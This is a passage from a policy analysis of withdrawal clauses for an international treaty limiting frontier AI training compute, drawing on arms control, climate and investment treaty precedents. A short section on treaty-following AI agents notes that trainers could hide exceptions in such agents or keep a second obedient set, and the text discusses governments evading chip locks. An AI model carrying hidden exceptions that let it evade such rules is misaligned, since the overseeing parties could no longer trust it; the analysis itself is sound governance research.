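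*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of agreements in a later sample. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, no end date and no escape clause (a clause that lets a party suspend a duty temporarily without leaving). An AI agreement with none of the three would therefore be very unusual.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between NATO's members and China to cap training compute, much as the MIRI draft does. Finke includes a right to withdraw largely because a state outside the agreement might manage to build frontier AI, and would leave it out if there were no such state. Finke's evidence is the controversial use of exit rights in two nuclear treaties and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval example doesn't really support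 omitting the clause, because that treaty did allow states to withdraw after a long minimum stay.

States have also left treaties that had no withdrawal clause. In 2005 the United States withdrew from an optional protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights, such as a foreign prisoner's right to contact a consulate. It gave no notice period, although the Vienna Convention's default is twelve months. When Senegal withdrew from two conventions on the law of the sea in 1971, Britain replied that it could not accept the withdrawal because the conventions did not permit one, but Senegal left anyway. In both cases the parties had never agreed how long a departing state must wait. An AI agreement should have a withdrawal clause, if only to secure that waiting period.

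### A minimum stay

Members of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time. Some investment treaties bar exit for the first five years, and others for decades. Huikuri and Shim describe an even stricter type that a government can end only during a set window. If the government misses the window, the treaty renews automatically.

The Washington Naval Treaty committed its parties for nearly fifteen years. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the size of their battleships and the calibre of their guns, and none of them could end the treaty before 31 December 1936. From that date, any party could end it for all five with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan, which wanted parity with Britain and the United States, gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest permitted date.

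Finke notes that several parties had by then broken the limits, in spirit or outright. But the treaty lasted its full term, and because a battleship took more than two years to build, the two years' notice gave the other navies time to prepare. Britain laid the keels of two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty lapsed. Japan began the *Yamato*, nearly twice the treaty's size limit, that November and took four years to complete it.

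The Paris Agreement on climate change bars withdrawal for a party's first three years and then requires a year's notice. Because the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, President Trump, who announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, could not give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the presidential election, and the United States rejoined under his successor 107 days later. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the real impact of the withdrawal. Their conclusion holds better for American membership than for American conduct, because Trump had said when he announced the withdrawal that the country would stop implementing the agreement at once.

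This protection had run out before the second American exit. The United States rejoined in February 2021, so its new three-year bar on withdrawal ended in February 2024. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he only had to give a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, with almost three years of his term remaining. Unless the administration changes its mind, the second absence will last about ten times as long as the first.

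Even 107 days would be a serious gap in an AI agreement. Under the same assumptions as the earlier breakout figures, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, about 370 times the MIRI draft's limit.

The MIRI draft sets no minimum period before a state may withdraw. Such a period would help most in the early years, when inspectors were still locating chips and either government might withdraw over a first dispute. Three years would follow the Paris Agreement, but a government that cannot predict what AI will look like in three years may refuse to sign. A bar on withdrawal also conflicts with a right to leave when a state's supreme interests are at stake, so the treaty would need to specify which prevails. A bar of a year or eighteen months would be easier to accept and would cover much of the early period. The argument for this shorter bar is plausible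 but untested, since no treaty offers a close precedent.

The United States and China would probably each want the other bound for longer than itself. Huikuri and Shim find a similar tension in investment treaties. Democracies that export capital agree to longer commitments when the country receiving the investment is less democratic, because they trust its promises less. But the terms apply to both sides, so if American negotiators demanded a long minimum period before withdrawal because they distrusted China, it would also restrict the next American president.

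### A fixed term or unlimited duration

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, shows that the typical agreement has an end date. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements in the sample had one, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Arms control treaties vary in duration. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, had unlimited duration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years.

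An end date makes an agreement easier for a cautious government to sign, but it also lets a government leave by waiting for the agreement to expire. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without either side having to withdraw.

Each required renewal adds to the risk that an agreement will lapse. If the United States and China each had a 90 percent chance of approving a renewal of an AI agreement, independently of each other, both would approve 81 percent of the time. The agreement would then have a 53 percent chance of surviving three renewals. If the agreement has unlimited duration, a distracted or divided government remains a party until it decides to leave.

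Finke points out a further problem for AI. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a larger training effort, and companies and others could organise their lobbying around the deadline. Britain laid battleship keels on New Year's Day 1937, which suggests that this is realistic. Finke still recommends a five-year term, partly to give the parties time to work out when to relax the limits. Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration in Article XV of the MIRI draft. For a ban on large training runs, unlimited duration is safer because developers would have no known end date to prepare for.

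### A duty to give reasons

Most exit clauses do not require a state to give reasons for withdrawing, and the usual notice is a formal letter of two or three paragraphs. The main exception is arms control treaties, which tend to use an extraordinary-events clause. This clause allows a state to withdraw if it decides for itself that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state normally has to say what those events were.

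The American exit from the ABM Treaty shows how little a requirement to cite "extraordinary events" restricts a determined government. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice. President Bush said the treaty hindered the country's ability to protect itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". These were possible future dangers, and a strict reader could have doubted that they were extraordinary events. President Putin called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it, and no court or committee had the power to rule otherwise.

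A tighter standard would probably not help, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let an outside body judge its supreme interests. A duty to give reasons still has some value, because it makes the withdrawing government defend its decision in public and may allow the other parties to address its complaint. The burden is small, and Helfer notes that states often explain their withdrawals from international labour conventions without being required to.

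Article XV of the MIRI draft copies the extraordinary-events formula but leaves out the withdrawing state's duty to state the events. This may be an oversight, and one added sentence would fix it. That sentence could also require evidence. If a government says it must leave because a non-party is building a huge data centre, it should show the other parties where the site is.

### How long the notice runs, and who receives it

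Koremenos and Nau found that exit clauses most often required twelve or six months' notice. Peacock and colleagues report that Koremenos and Nau also found, among 86 agreements, longer notice periods where members had more to gain by cheating. Those 86 were apparently the agreements in the sample that had an exit clause. Of the 619 environmental treaties that Peacock and colleagues examined, about 34 percent required exactly a year's notice, just over a quarter required less, and about 36 percent gave no period.

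Arms control fits this pattern poorly. Cheating on an arms treaty can bring a large advantage, yet several of the best-known treaties have short notice periods. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months and the Chemical Weapons Convention ninety days. Governments seem to want a quick way out when their security is at stake, even though their rivals get one too.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Must the leaver state its reasons? | Who has left |
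|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | No | Japan, which ended the treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | Yes | North Korea (disputed) |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | Yes | United States, which ended the treaty |
| Landmine ban | Unlimited | 6 months, longer in war | Yes | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
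| Paris Agreement | No end date | 1 year, after 3 years as a party | No | United States, twice |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | No | Not in force |

The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period was long enough because missile defences take years to build. The United States and Russia used part of the time to conclude a new treaty on nuclear warheads, which they signed in May 2002. The United States broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska two days after the ABM Treaty ended that June, and installed the first interceptor there in July 2004. Russia therefore had about two and a half years' warning, of which the withdrawal clause provided six months and construction provided the rest.

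North Korea's exit from the NPT shows what can go wrong with a short notice period. Article X requires three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the extraordinary events. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors had asked to see two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. The Security Council urged it to reconsider, American diplomats opened talks, and on 11 June, one day before the exit would have taken effect, North Korea suspended its notice. The three-month wait had left time for diplomacy, which helped lead to a deal the following year that froze North Korea's plutonium production until late 2002.

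On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after all, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It said it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and would be out the next day. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule on pausing one and restarting it ten years later.

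Governments still disagree about whether North Korea's exit from the treaty was valid. Finke reports that many parties do not recognise it and that the United States considers North Korea to be violating the treaty. At a meeting of the parties in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to rule on the question. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

An AI agreement should specify that a withdrawal notice lapses once a state revokes or suspends it, and that any new notice runs for the full period. The MIRI draft has no such rule. Without one, a government could let eleven and a half months of its twelve-month notice period pass, suspend the notice in return for concessions, and then claim indefinitely that it was two weeks from being able to withdraw.

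Negotiators should also check whether the notice period would let a state leave before its compliance is assessed. Canada gave a year's notice under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect in mid-December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the first period for meeting emissions targets. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. If an AI agreement set yearly compute budgets, a withdrawing state should have to account for the compute it used that year before leaving.

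The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing state to notify only the agreement's technical body. That body would run the inspections and needs to know, but withdrawal is a political event, and the other governments should be told directly on the same day. Copying the NPT's list of recipients, which includes the UN Security Council, would have no downside. The Council could do little against the United States or China, but it could be useful when a smaller state gives notice.

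### Whether to bar exit during armed conflict

Some treaties, like the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, delay a state's withdrawal if it is at war. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, a denunciation takes effect after a year, but a state that was in a conflict when it gave notice stays bound until peace. Rules for wartime are of little use if a government can drop them when a war starts. Under the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, withdrawal takes six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at the end of that period stays bound until the conflict is over.

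No party had ever left the landmine ban before 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice, citing the growing military threat from Russia, which has never joined. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. They gave their reasons and waited the full six months, and the bar on leaving during a war did not apply because none of them was at war. The bar may have encouraged them to go early, since a government that fears an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace.

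Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion since 2022, so it could not lawfully withdraw until the war ended. In July 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined. Several other parties objected that the convention does not permit suspension. They have a strong legal case, because a power to suspend in wartime would defeat the purpose of barring withdrawal during a war. But their objections did not give Ukraine a reason to lift the suspension while Russian forces were using mines against it.

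The Washington Naval Treaty took the opposite approach and let a party suspend its obligations during a war that affected its naval security. Neither approach suits an AI agreement well. If the United States and China were at war, a clause forbidding withdrawal would hardly restrain them, and a clause allowing suspension would remove the limits when both governments were most tempted to take risks with new systems. The MIRI draft does not address war, and leaving it out may be the best negotiators can do.

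An open investigation would be a better trigger for delaying withdrawal than a war. Without such a rule, a state that expected an adverse finding could give notice and leave before the inspectors reported. The delay would need a limit, perhaps six months, so that rivals could not keep a state in the agreement by opening one investigation after another.

### Twelve months or four

Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and Finke recommends four. The proposals cover similar restrictions, but the notice periods differ because they are meant to protect different parties.

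Scher and colleagues focus on the states that stay, and worry that if one country withdrew to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. They want a notice period long enough for the withdrawing state to show that it will be unable to train dangerous systems, partly by giving up its AI chips. They expect nearly every state to join eventually. Since the coalition would disrupt an outsider's superintelligence project, by force if necessary, a party that felt threatened would have other remedies before it needed to leave.

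Finke wants the notice period for withdrawal to be short enough for parties to respond to a threat. In Finke's scenario, a non-party that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build a data centre. Finke argues that the leading parties should be free to respond before it is finished. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Finke uses the shorter figure for the notice period. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

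A long notice period can put a threatened party at a large disadvantage. Suppose an outsider builds a site with 100,000 H100s in four months, and a party gives notice on the day construction starts. A four-month notice period would end when the site opens, but a twelve-month period would bind the party for another eight months, in which the outsider could perform about 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 840 times the MIRI limit.

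But short notice is a problem when the withdrawing state is itself the threat, because the other parties then want as much warning as possible. The table shows how much warning they would have before a forbidden training run could start. If the state obeys the clause, the warning is the notice period or the construction time, whichever is longer, but if it ignores the clause, the warning is only the construction time. The table assumes that the state may build during the notice period and keeps its chips, which the MIRI draft would not allow.

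| Leaver's position | Obeys 4 months' notice | Obeys 12 months' notice | Ignores the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must build a data centre, fastest case | 4 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Must build a gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Already has 100,000 H100s | 4 months | 12 months | Almost none |

The length of the notice period makes no difference for the gigawatt site, because construction takes at least as long as either period. It matters most in the bottom row, where only the notice period delays the withdrawing state, and only if that state complies with it. The United States and China would both be in this row, because they would keep large monitored data centres for running existing models.

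Finke's four months also depend on the generous assumption that the threatened party will discover the outsider's project almost as soon as it begins and decide within days to withdraw. On 1 April 2025, Finland's prime minister announced the plan to leave the landmine ban, but Finland did not give notice until 10 July, after parliament had voted, and its withdrawal took effect the following January. At that pace, a four-month notice period would mean more than seven months between announcement and exit.

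An outsider might not need a frontier data centre either. A company could assemble a cluster of 1,000 H100s in an existing building. The cluster would cost about $31 million at the price given earlier and could reach the MIRI limit in 29 days. Finke acknowledges that construction times would fall if the agreement restricted smaller facilities. If the notice period matched the quickest way past a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, it would shrink to weeks and give the remaining parties hardly any protection.

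Negotiators can set two notice periods for withdrawal. The standard period could be twelve months, which is the most common in environmental treaties and so the most familiar to ministries. It could fall to four months if the agreement's technical body confirmed that a named non-party had, or was building, the capacity to exceed the limit. The United States and China should be able to overturn that finding only together, since otherwise either could block the other's early withdrawal. A party using the shorter period would also have to be exempt from giving up its chips, since it could not train without them. The parties should be suspicious of a government that claimed the shorter period but would not share its evidence, or that had placed large orders for chips before it reported any threat.

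Raising the limit for everyone may be a better response to a real outsider, because then nobody has to leave. But a government will want to know that it can withdraw if the others refuse to raise it.

### The state that will not wait

One objection is that a government determined to race will not wait out a year of notice, or even four months, but will expel the inspectors and start training. Scher and colleagues admit that the problem is hard, and point out that North Korea left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The numbers in the right-hand column of the table illustrate the same point.

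However, most threats to leave would probably be bargaining moves, as they are in international organisations. The notice period then gives the parties time to negotiate, as it did with North Korea in 1993. It can also run past an election, as the first American notice under the Paris Agreement did.

The clause also affects people below the head of government. If each party has written the training limit into its domestic law, a withdrawal notice would not repeal that law. A company that relied on a minister's word and trained early could be prosecuted under the next government. Its lawyers and engineers would know this, and some might refuse to take part or might tell the inspectors. Such resistance is more likely in the United States than in China, where courts and employees have less room to resist the government.

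A required notice period also makes a racing state easier to identify. If states could leave overnight, a government could withdraw and begin a huge training run the same day without breaking any rule, and its rivals would have to argue about its intentions. With twelve months' notice, the same training run would clearly violate the agreement because the state would still be a party. The others could suspend their own limits or impose the agreed penalties without first debating whether the state had left.

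The other parties would need to act quickly, because proof of the training itself might come too late. The withdrawal clause should therefore say that expelling inspectors or disabling monitoring equipment during the notice period is a material breach. They could then respond on the first day, before they knew what the chips were doing.

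## Making membership worth more than leaving

A withdrawal clause only delays a government that already wants to leave. A government stays while the benefits of membership, plus the harm it would suffer for leaving, exceed what it expects to gain outside the agreement. In an AI agreement, the benefits might include access to chips and models, and the restraint of rivals. The harm from leaving would include sanctions and damaged relations. The gain from leaving is mainly the value of a lead in AI, multiplied by the chance of getting and keeping one.

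As an invented example, suppose that rivals' restraint is worth $30 billion to each member. A state that leaves would lose $50 billion to sanctions but have a 20 percent chance of gaining a lasting lead. One state makes most of its own chips and would lose only $20 billion if the members stopped supplying it. Another imports nearly all its chips and would lose $150 billion.

| | Benefits plus exit costs | If a lead is worth $100 billion | If a lead is worth $1 trillion |
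|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own chips | $100 billion | Gains $20 billion outside, so stays | Gains $200 billion outside, so leaves |
| Imports its chips | $230 billion | Gains $20 billion outside, so stays | Gains $200 billion outside, so stays |

If a government thinks a lead is worth $10 trillion and has a 20 percent chance of winning it, its expected gain is $2 trillion, far more than any plausible trade penalty. Negotiators could still change its decision by lowering its chance of success. If leaving meant giving up its chips, and the chance fell to 0.5 percent, the expected gain would be $50 billion and both states would stay. Trade and aid can therefore hold a state in by making membership more valuable, and hardware controls can do so by making a race outside less likely to succeed.

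### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. One chlorine atom can react with up to 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009). The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* says the protocol began with 46 countries, including most of the big producers, and reached universal membership in 2009.

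The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly to stay outside. *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) gave members one year from the protocol's entry into force to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members. A 1990 amendment also banned exports of the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993. Members drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stopped importing them from non-members. The protocol also allowed for a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but in 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible.

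A non-member could avoid the limits by following the protocol's rules and submitting data to prove it. The text published by UNEP also treats a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A member that refused to ratify a later amendment could therefore lose trade in the chemicals the amendment covered.

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, identifies two purposes for such rules: to encourage states to join, and to stop non-members from benefiting from members' efforts without making their own. Brack reports that the protocol's negotiators later disagreed about the main aim. Some thought it was to maximise membership, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries without controls.

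Poorer states also got help. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* lists their ability to pay among the main concerns in the negotiations. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to meet the deadlines. In 1990 the members also set up the Multilateral Fund, initially with $240 million, to pay these countries' extra costs of switching. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

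The protocol's procedure for states that break its rules starts with a ten-member committee. Another member state, the secretariat, or the state struggling to comply can report a problem to the committee. The committee looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all member states. The meeting can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the protocol, including trading rights.

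### Russia's missed deadline

Werksman's *Compliance and Transition* (1996) describes the procedure's hardest early test. In May 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending production and use of several chemicals. It was the region's only producer, so at least twenty neighbouring economies depended on its supplies. Russia asked for up to five more years, money, and freedom from new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union had made the original promise and that the Soviet collapse had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Werksman thinks Russia meant these legal arguments to win sympathy, since it never tried to use them to leave.

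The committee treated Russia's statement as a report against itself, so the procedure could begin before the deadline. In December 1995 the members adopted a package over Russia's objections. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* let Russia export the chemicals to industrialised members among the former Soviet republics, provided those states did not re-export them. It also recommended international aid, but tied payment to annual reports and to settling any questions with the committee. Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the money came through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects. The GEF required Russia to remain a member.

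According to UNEP, Russia's use of CFCs, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. The World Bank put Russia's production of all the controlled chemicals at 12,070 tonnes in 1998, down from 118,000 in 1990. Donors then paid to close Russia's CFC factories, which held almost half of the world's remaining CFC capacity, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. The factories closed in December 2000, so Russia took almost exactly the five extra years it had asked for, although the members had never formally granted them.

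The aid does not fully explain Russia's compliance. Russia itself attributed its compliance up to 1995 to the slump in its industry. But Russia could have left after a notice period, and Werksman gives good reasons why it stayed. By leaving, it would have lost a potentially lucrative market in developing countries and trade in products containing the chemicals. Its weak economy also depended on the goodwill of the governments that supported the protocol.

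### Design or cheap substitutes?

The protocol's task was also easier than an AI agreement's would be. The OECD notes that the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol. Chemical companies could develop and sell replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would eventually bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. With benefits so much larger than costs, the United States would have had reason to cut CFCs even if few other countries did.

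Cheap substitutes explain why the leading producers wanted an agreement. They explain less well why nearly everyone else joined, because a poor country could have kept using the old chemicals while others repaired the ozone layer. South Korea at first expanded its CFC production, then joined in 1992 when it saw the consequences of being excluded from members' markets. The book *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, also by Brack, concludes that the trade rules contributed significantly to attracting members. The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that the Fund mattered too. This is good case evidence, though nobody can observe how many states would have joined without these provisions.

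The Montreal Protocol therefore offers an AI agreement a promising way to attract countries that import their chips. It is much less useful as a guide to keeping a leading state in the agreement when that state badly wants the forbidden technology, because no major power wanted CFCs that much.

### Kyoto's avoidable penalty

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that Canada left in 2012, had a penalty that looked stricter. A state that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But governments negotiated the targets for the next period, so a state expecting a penalty could ask for an easier target or refuse to accept any target.

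Canada was far from its Kyoto target of cutting emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at about C$14 billion, mostly for buying permits abroad. Leaving avoided that cost and put little at risk except Canada's reputation, because Kyoto placed no trade limits on outsiders and the United States, Canada's largest trading partner, had never ratified it.

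A larger penalty for missing the target would have given Canada even more reason to leave. Under an AI agreement, a fine for exceeding a compute limit would also give a state a reason to leave, unless it still owed the fine afterward or lost something valuable by leaving.

### Duties that outlast membership

Investment treaties deal with withdrawal through survival clauses. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign energy investors and lets them bring claims against governments before arbitrators. When a state leaves, the treaty protects existing investments for another twenty years.

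Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016. At about the same time, its parliament banned oil drilling near the coast, which ended an offshore project owned by the British company Rockhopper. Rockhopper filed its claim in 2017, after Italy left, and in 2022 the arbitrators ordered Italy to pay about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a defect in how the tribunal was formed. It did not find that Italy's departure had ended the treaty's protection of the investment.

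France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, and the EU followed in June 2025, largely because they saw the treaty as an obstacle to climate policy. The treaty's twenty-year survival clause runs until 2045 for the EU. In 2024 the EU and 26 of its members declared that the treaty, including this clause, does not cover claims by an investor from one member state against another member state, but the declaration does not affect claims by Japanese or Swiss investors.

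The clause can bind a state that never ratified. Voon and Mitchell explain in *Ending International Investment Agreements* that Russia signed the treaty in 1994 and agreed to apply it provisionally, as far as its own laws allowed. Russia ended that arrangement in 2009, but investments made in the meantime may be protected until October 2029. Collecting an award is harder. In 2014 arbitrators awarded shareholders in the oil company Yukos more than $50 billion against Russia under the treaty, and Russia has not paid.

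Gordon and Pohl (2015), in *Investment Treaties over Time*, found survival clauses in 97 percent of 2,061 investment treaties, with an average length of 12.5 years. They calculated that if one party to every treaty in force in 2014 gave notice as soon as it could, almost 70 percent of the treaties could end within a year, but more than 90 percent would still have some effect in 2025. By 2014 states had ended only nineteen of the treaties unilaterally. Sixteen of those exits came after 2011, when some governments turned against these treaties despite the clauses, so the low total does not prove that the clauses kept states from leaving.

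A long survival period may also change which states leave. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, argues that ending a treaty can be a bargaining move. The survival clause protects existing investors but not new ones, which gives the other government a reason to negotiate a replacement. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, starting a ten-year survival period, and the two signed a new treaty in 2018. Across 473 treaties, Wu finds that states whose business-climate ranking had improved were more likely to end a treaty unilaterally than by other means. The idea that a long survival period affects which states leave is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the main results do not test the period's length, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the effect is stronger for long periods or short ones.

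Investors have a financial reason to enforce these clauses, whereas under an AI agreement other governments would have to do it. Extending the training limit for two years after withdrawal would be much the same as adding two years to the notice period, and a state racing to develop AI would ignore either. Survival clauses are better suited to duties that a departing state might keep, such as protecting secrets its inspectors had learned and allowing monitoring of any chips it had received through the agreement. American nuclear cooperation agreements similarly let the United States demand the return of material and equipment if the receiving state tests a nuclear device.

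### Sharing chips with members, and denying them to outsiders

MIRI's proposed plan for attracting states resembles the Montreal Protocol. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and the machines for making them, and members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

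Parts of this already exist. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines, and the EU shares supercomputers among its member states. At the price given earlier, the chips alone for a shared cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. The agreement should give members computing time rather than chips, so that a state loses access on the day it leaves. A state that had received chips could still use them in an AI race after leaving.

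The states that control the supply could abuse this system. The United States might threaten to cut off a member over a tariff dispute, and members that feared this would build up their own stocks or buy from China. Letting only the agreement's technical body suspend access, and only for a breach, would reduce this risk. Import bans would have the same weakness as the ozone treaty's abandoned rule on products made with CFCs. Officials can block a foreign chatbot but cannot easily tell whether a forbidden model helped to design an imported drug.

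### What the MIRI draft requires of a state that leaves

Article XV of the MIRI draft goes much further than a survival clause. A departing state must, under supervision and before its notice period ends, either move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approves or make them permanently inoperable. Under paragraph 4, it can still face the draft's protective actions as a non-party if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

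Scher and colleagues say they found no ready precedent for these duties, but they cite the 2006 UN sanctions on North Korea as a case where other states acted against a country that had already left a treaty. They aim to make such action less necessary, since a state without the hardware would pose little threat.

Under the duty to surrender hardware, a country with a million H100s would give up about $31 billion worth of chips, along with the services that ran on them. South Korea would have to dismantle some of its largest factories. A government that intended to race would refuse, so the duty would mostly bind states leaving for some other reason, such as the cost of inspections. Against a racing state, the duty would serve as a warning, because other members would see the state refuse to start moving or disabling chips months before its notice expired.

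The draft's Article XV also does not say whether a departing Council member keeps its vote on where its chips may go. The United States and China are the Council's only initial members. If the United States withdrew, it could block every proposed site if it kept its vote, and China, its main rival, would decide alone if it didn't. The parties should agree on neutral storage sites before the treaty enters into force, and let the departing state disable chips on its own territory while inspectors watch.

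### Locks on the chips themselves

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft, including a chip that needs regular permission from several parties to keep working. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe related proposals, including offline licences and built-in limits on computation, but concede that not all of the hardware mechanisms are ready to deploy.

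In one possible licensing system, each chip would store keys to verify licences and a counter to track its use. Each licence would allow a fixed amount of computation and need signatures from, say, two of three licensing parties. Operators could load licences without an internet connection. If a state left and the others stopped signing, its chips would stop working when their current licences ran out.

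The length of the licence matters because a site could keep training until it expired. On the earlier assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s that had just renewed a thirty-day licence could perform about 10^26 FLOP before it stopped, a hundred times the MIRI limit. Even a one-day licence would allow about three and a half times the limit. To prevent even one forbidden run, licences would have to last less than seven hours, and then an ordinary fault in the licensing system could shut down hospitals and banks. Licences could last longer if the locks also limited how many chips could work together, which would make a large training run much harder while still allowing everyday use.

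Other options would let one party switch off another's clusters directly, or put important clusters in a third country that could seize them.

| Method | What exists today | Main cost | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences from several parties | Chips that check for signed software; multi-party licensing is only a proposal | New chip designs, and years of older chips without locks | Any group of licensing parties large enough to withhold approval |
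| Mutual shut-off | Remote management within companies, but no shared switch between rival states | Loss of civilian AI services when a government uses it | The rival government, or a hacker with its keys |
| Clusters in third countries | Commercial data centres abroad | Less control over sensitive data and systems | The host government, by threatening seizure |

Mutual shut-off would be especially dangerous in a crisis over something else. If China and the United States were close to war over Taiwan, each might fear that the other was about to disable its data centres, and try to act first. Requiring a third party's approval for a shut-off would reduce this risk but make shut-offs slower. Each government would also have a strong reason to find a secret way around the lock on its own chips, so inspectors would have to keep testing the locks.

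### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a different approach, in which states deploy AI agents that loyally follow instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. An agent running a government data centre, for example, would refuse to schedule a forbidden training run. If much of a government's work depended on such agents, a leader who wanted to cheat would first have to replace them.

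Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained on material that includes the laws of war. These models are still far from an agent that two hostile governments would both trust. The proposal leaves technical problems unsolved and does not settle who is responsible for the agent's actions or how it should interpret the treaty. It also focuses on agents that states deploy, although private companies do most frontier training.

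Every new version of the agent would need testing, and the other side would need proof that the version in use was the one it had tested. Whoever trained the agents could hide exceptions in them, and a government could keep a second set that obeyed only its own orders. Once a state had withdrawn and was no longer bound, the treaty would give its agents no reason to refuse orders it had prohibited. The agents might help keep a member compliant during the notice period, but they would not stop it from leaving.

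### Why a superpower might refuse to join

The main objection to all these measures is that a superpower may refuse to enter an agreement it cannot leave. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear materials under an international authority and allow no veto over punishing violators. An American president might likewise be unable to persuade Congress to let China help decide what happens to American chips.

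MIRI replies that staying outside would be unattractive too. A state that joined could run existing models on a secure supply of chips, while an outsider would struggle to get chips and would face disruption if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to sign only once they understand the danger, and a leader who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would have less reason to want an easy exit.

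This answers the objection fairly well for a country that imports its chips. It is less convincing for the United States, because a coalition without it might not be strong enough to deny chips to anyone. A frightened president might sign, but a successor who thought the danger exaggerated would resent what the country would lose by leaving.

High exit costs can deter governments from joining an agreement. Suppose a government values joining at 100 if the agreement works, and thinks this is 80 percent likely. If the agreement fails, the government will leave and pay the exit cost. With an exit cost of 50, joining has an expected value of 70. With an exit cost of 500, the expected value is minus 20, so the government stays out. But its rival would face the same exit cost. If that raised the chance of success to 90 percent, joining would be worth 40 even at the higher cost. Governments will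 therefore accept severe exit costs only if they believe those costs will keep the other side in, and chip locks do not yet justify that confidence.

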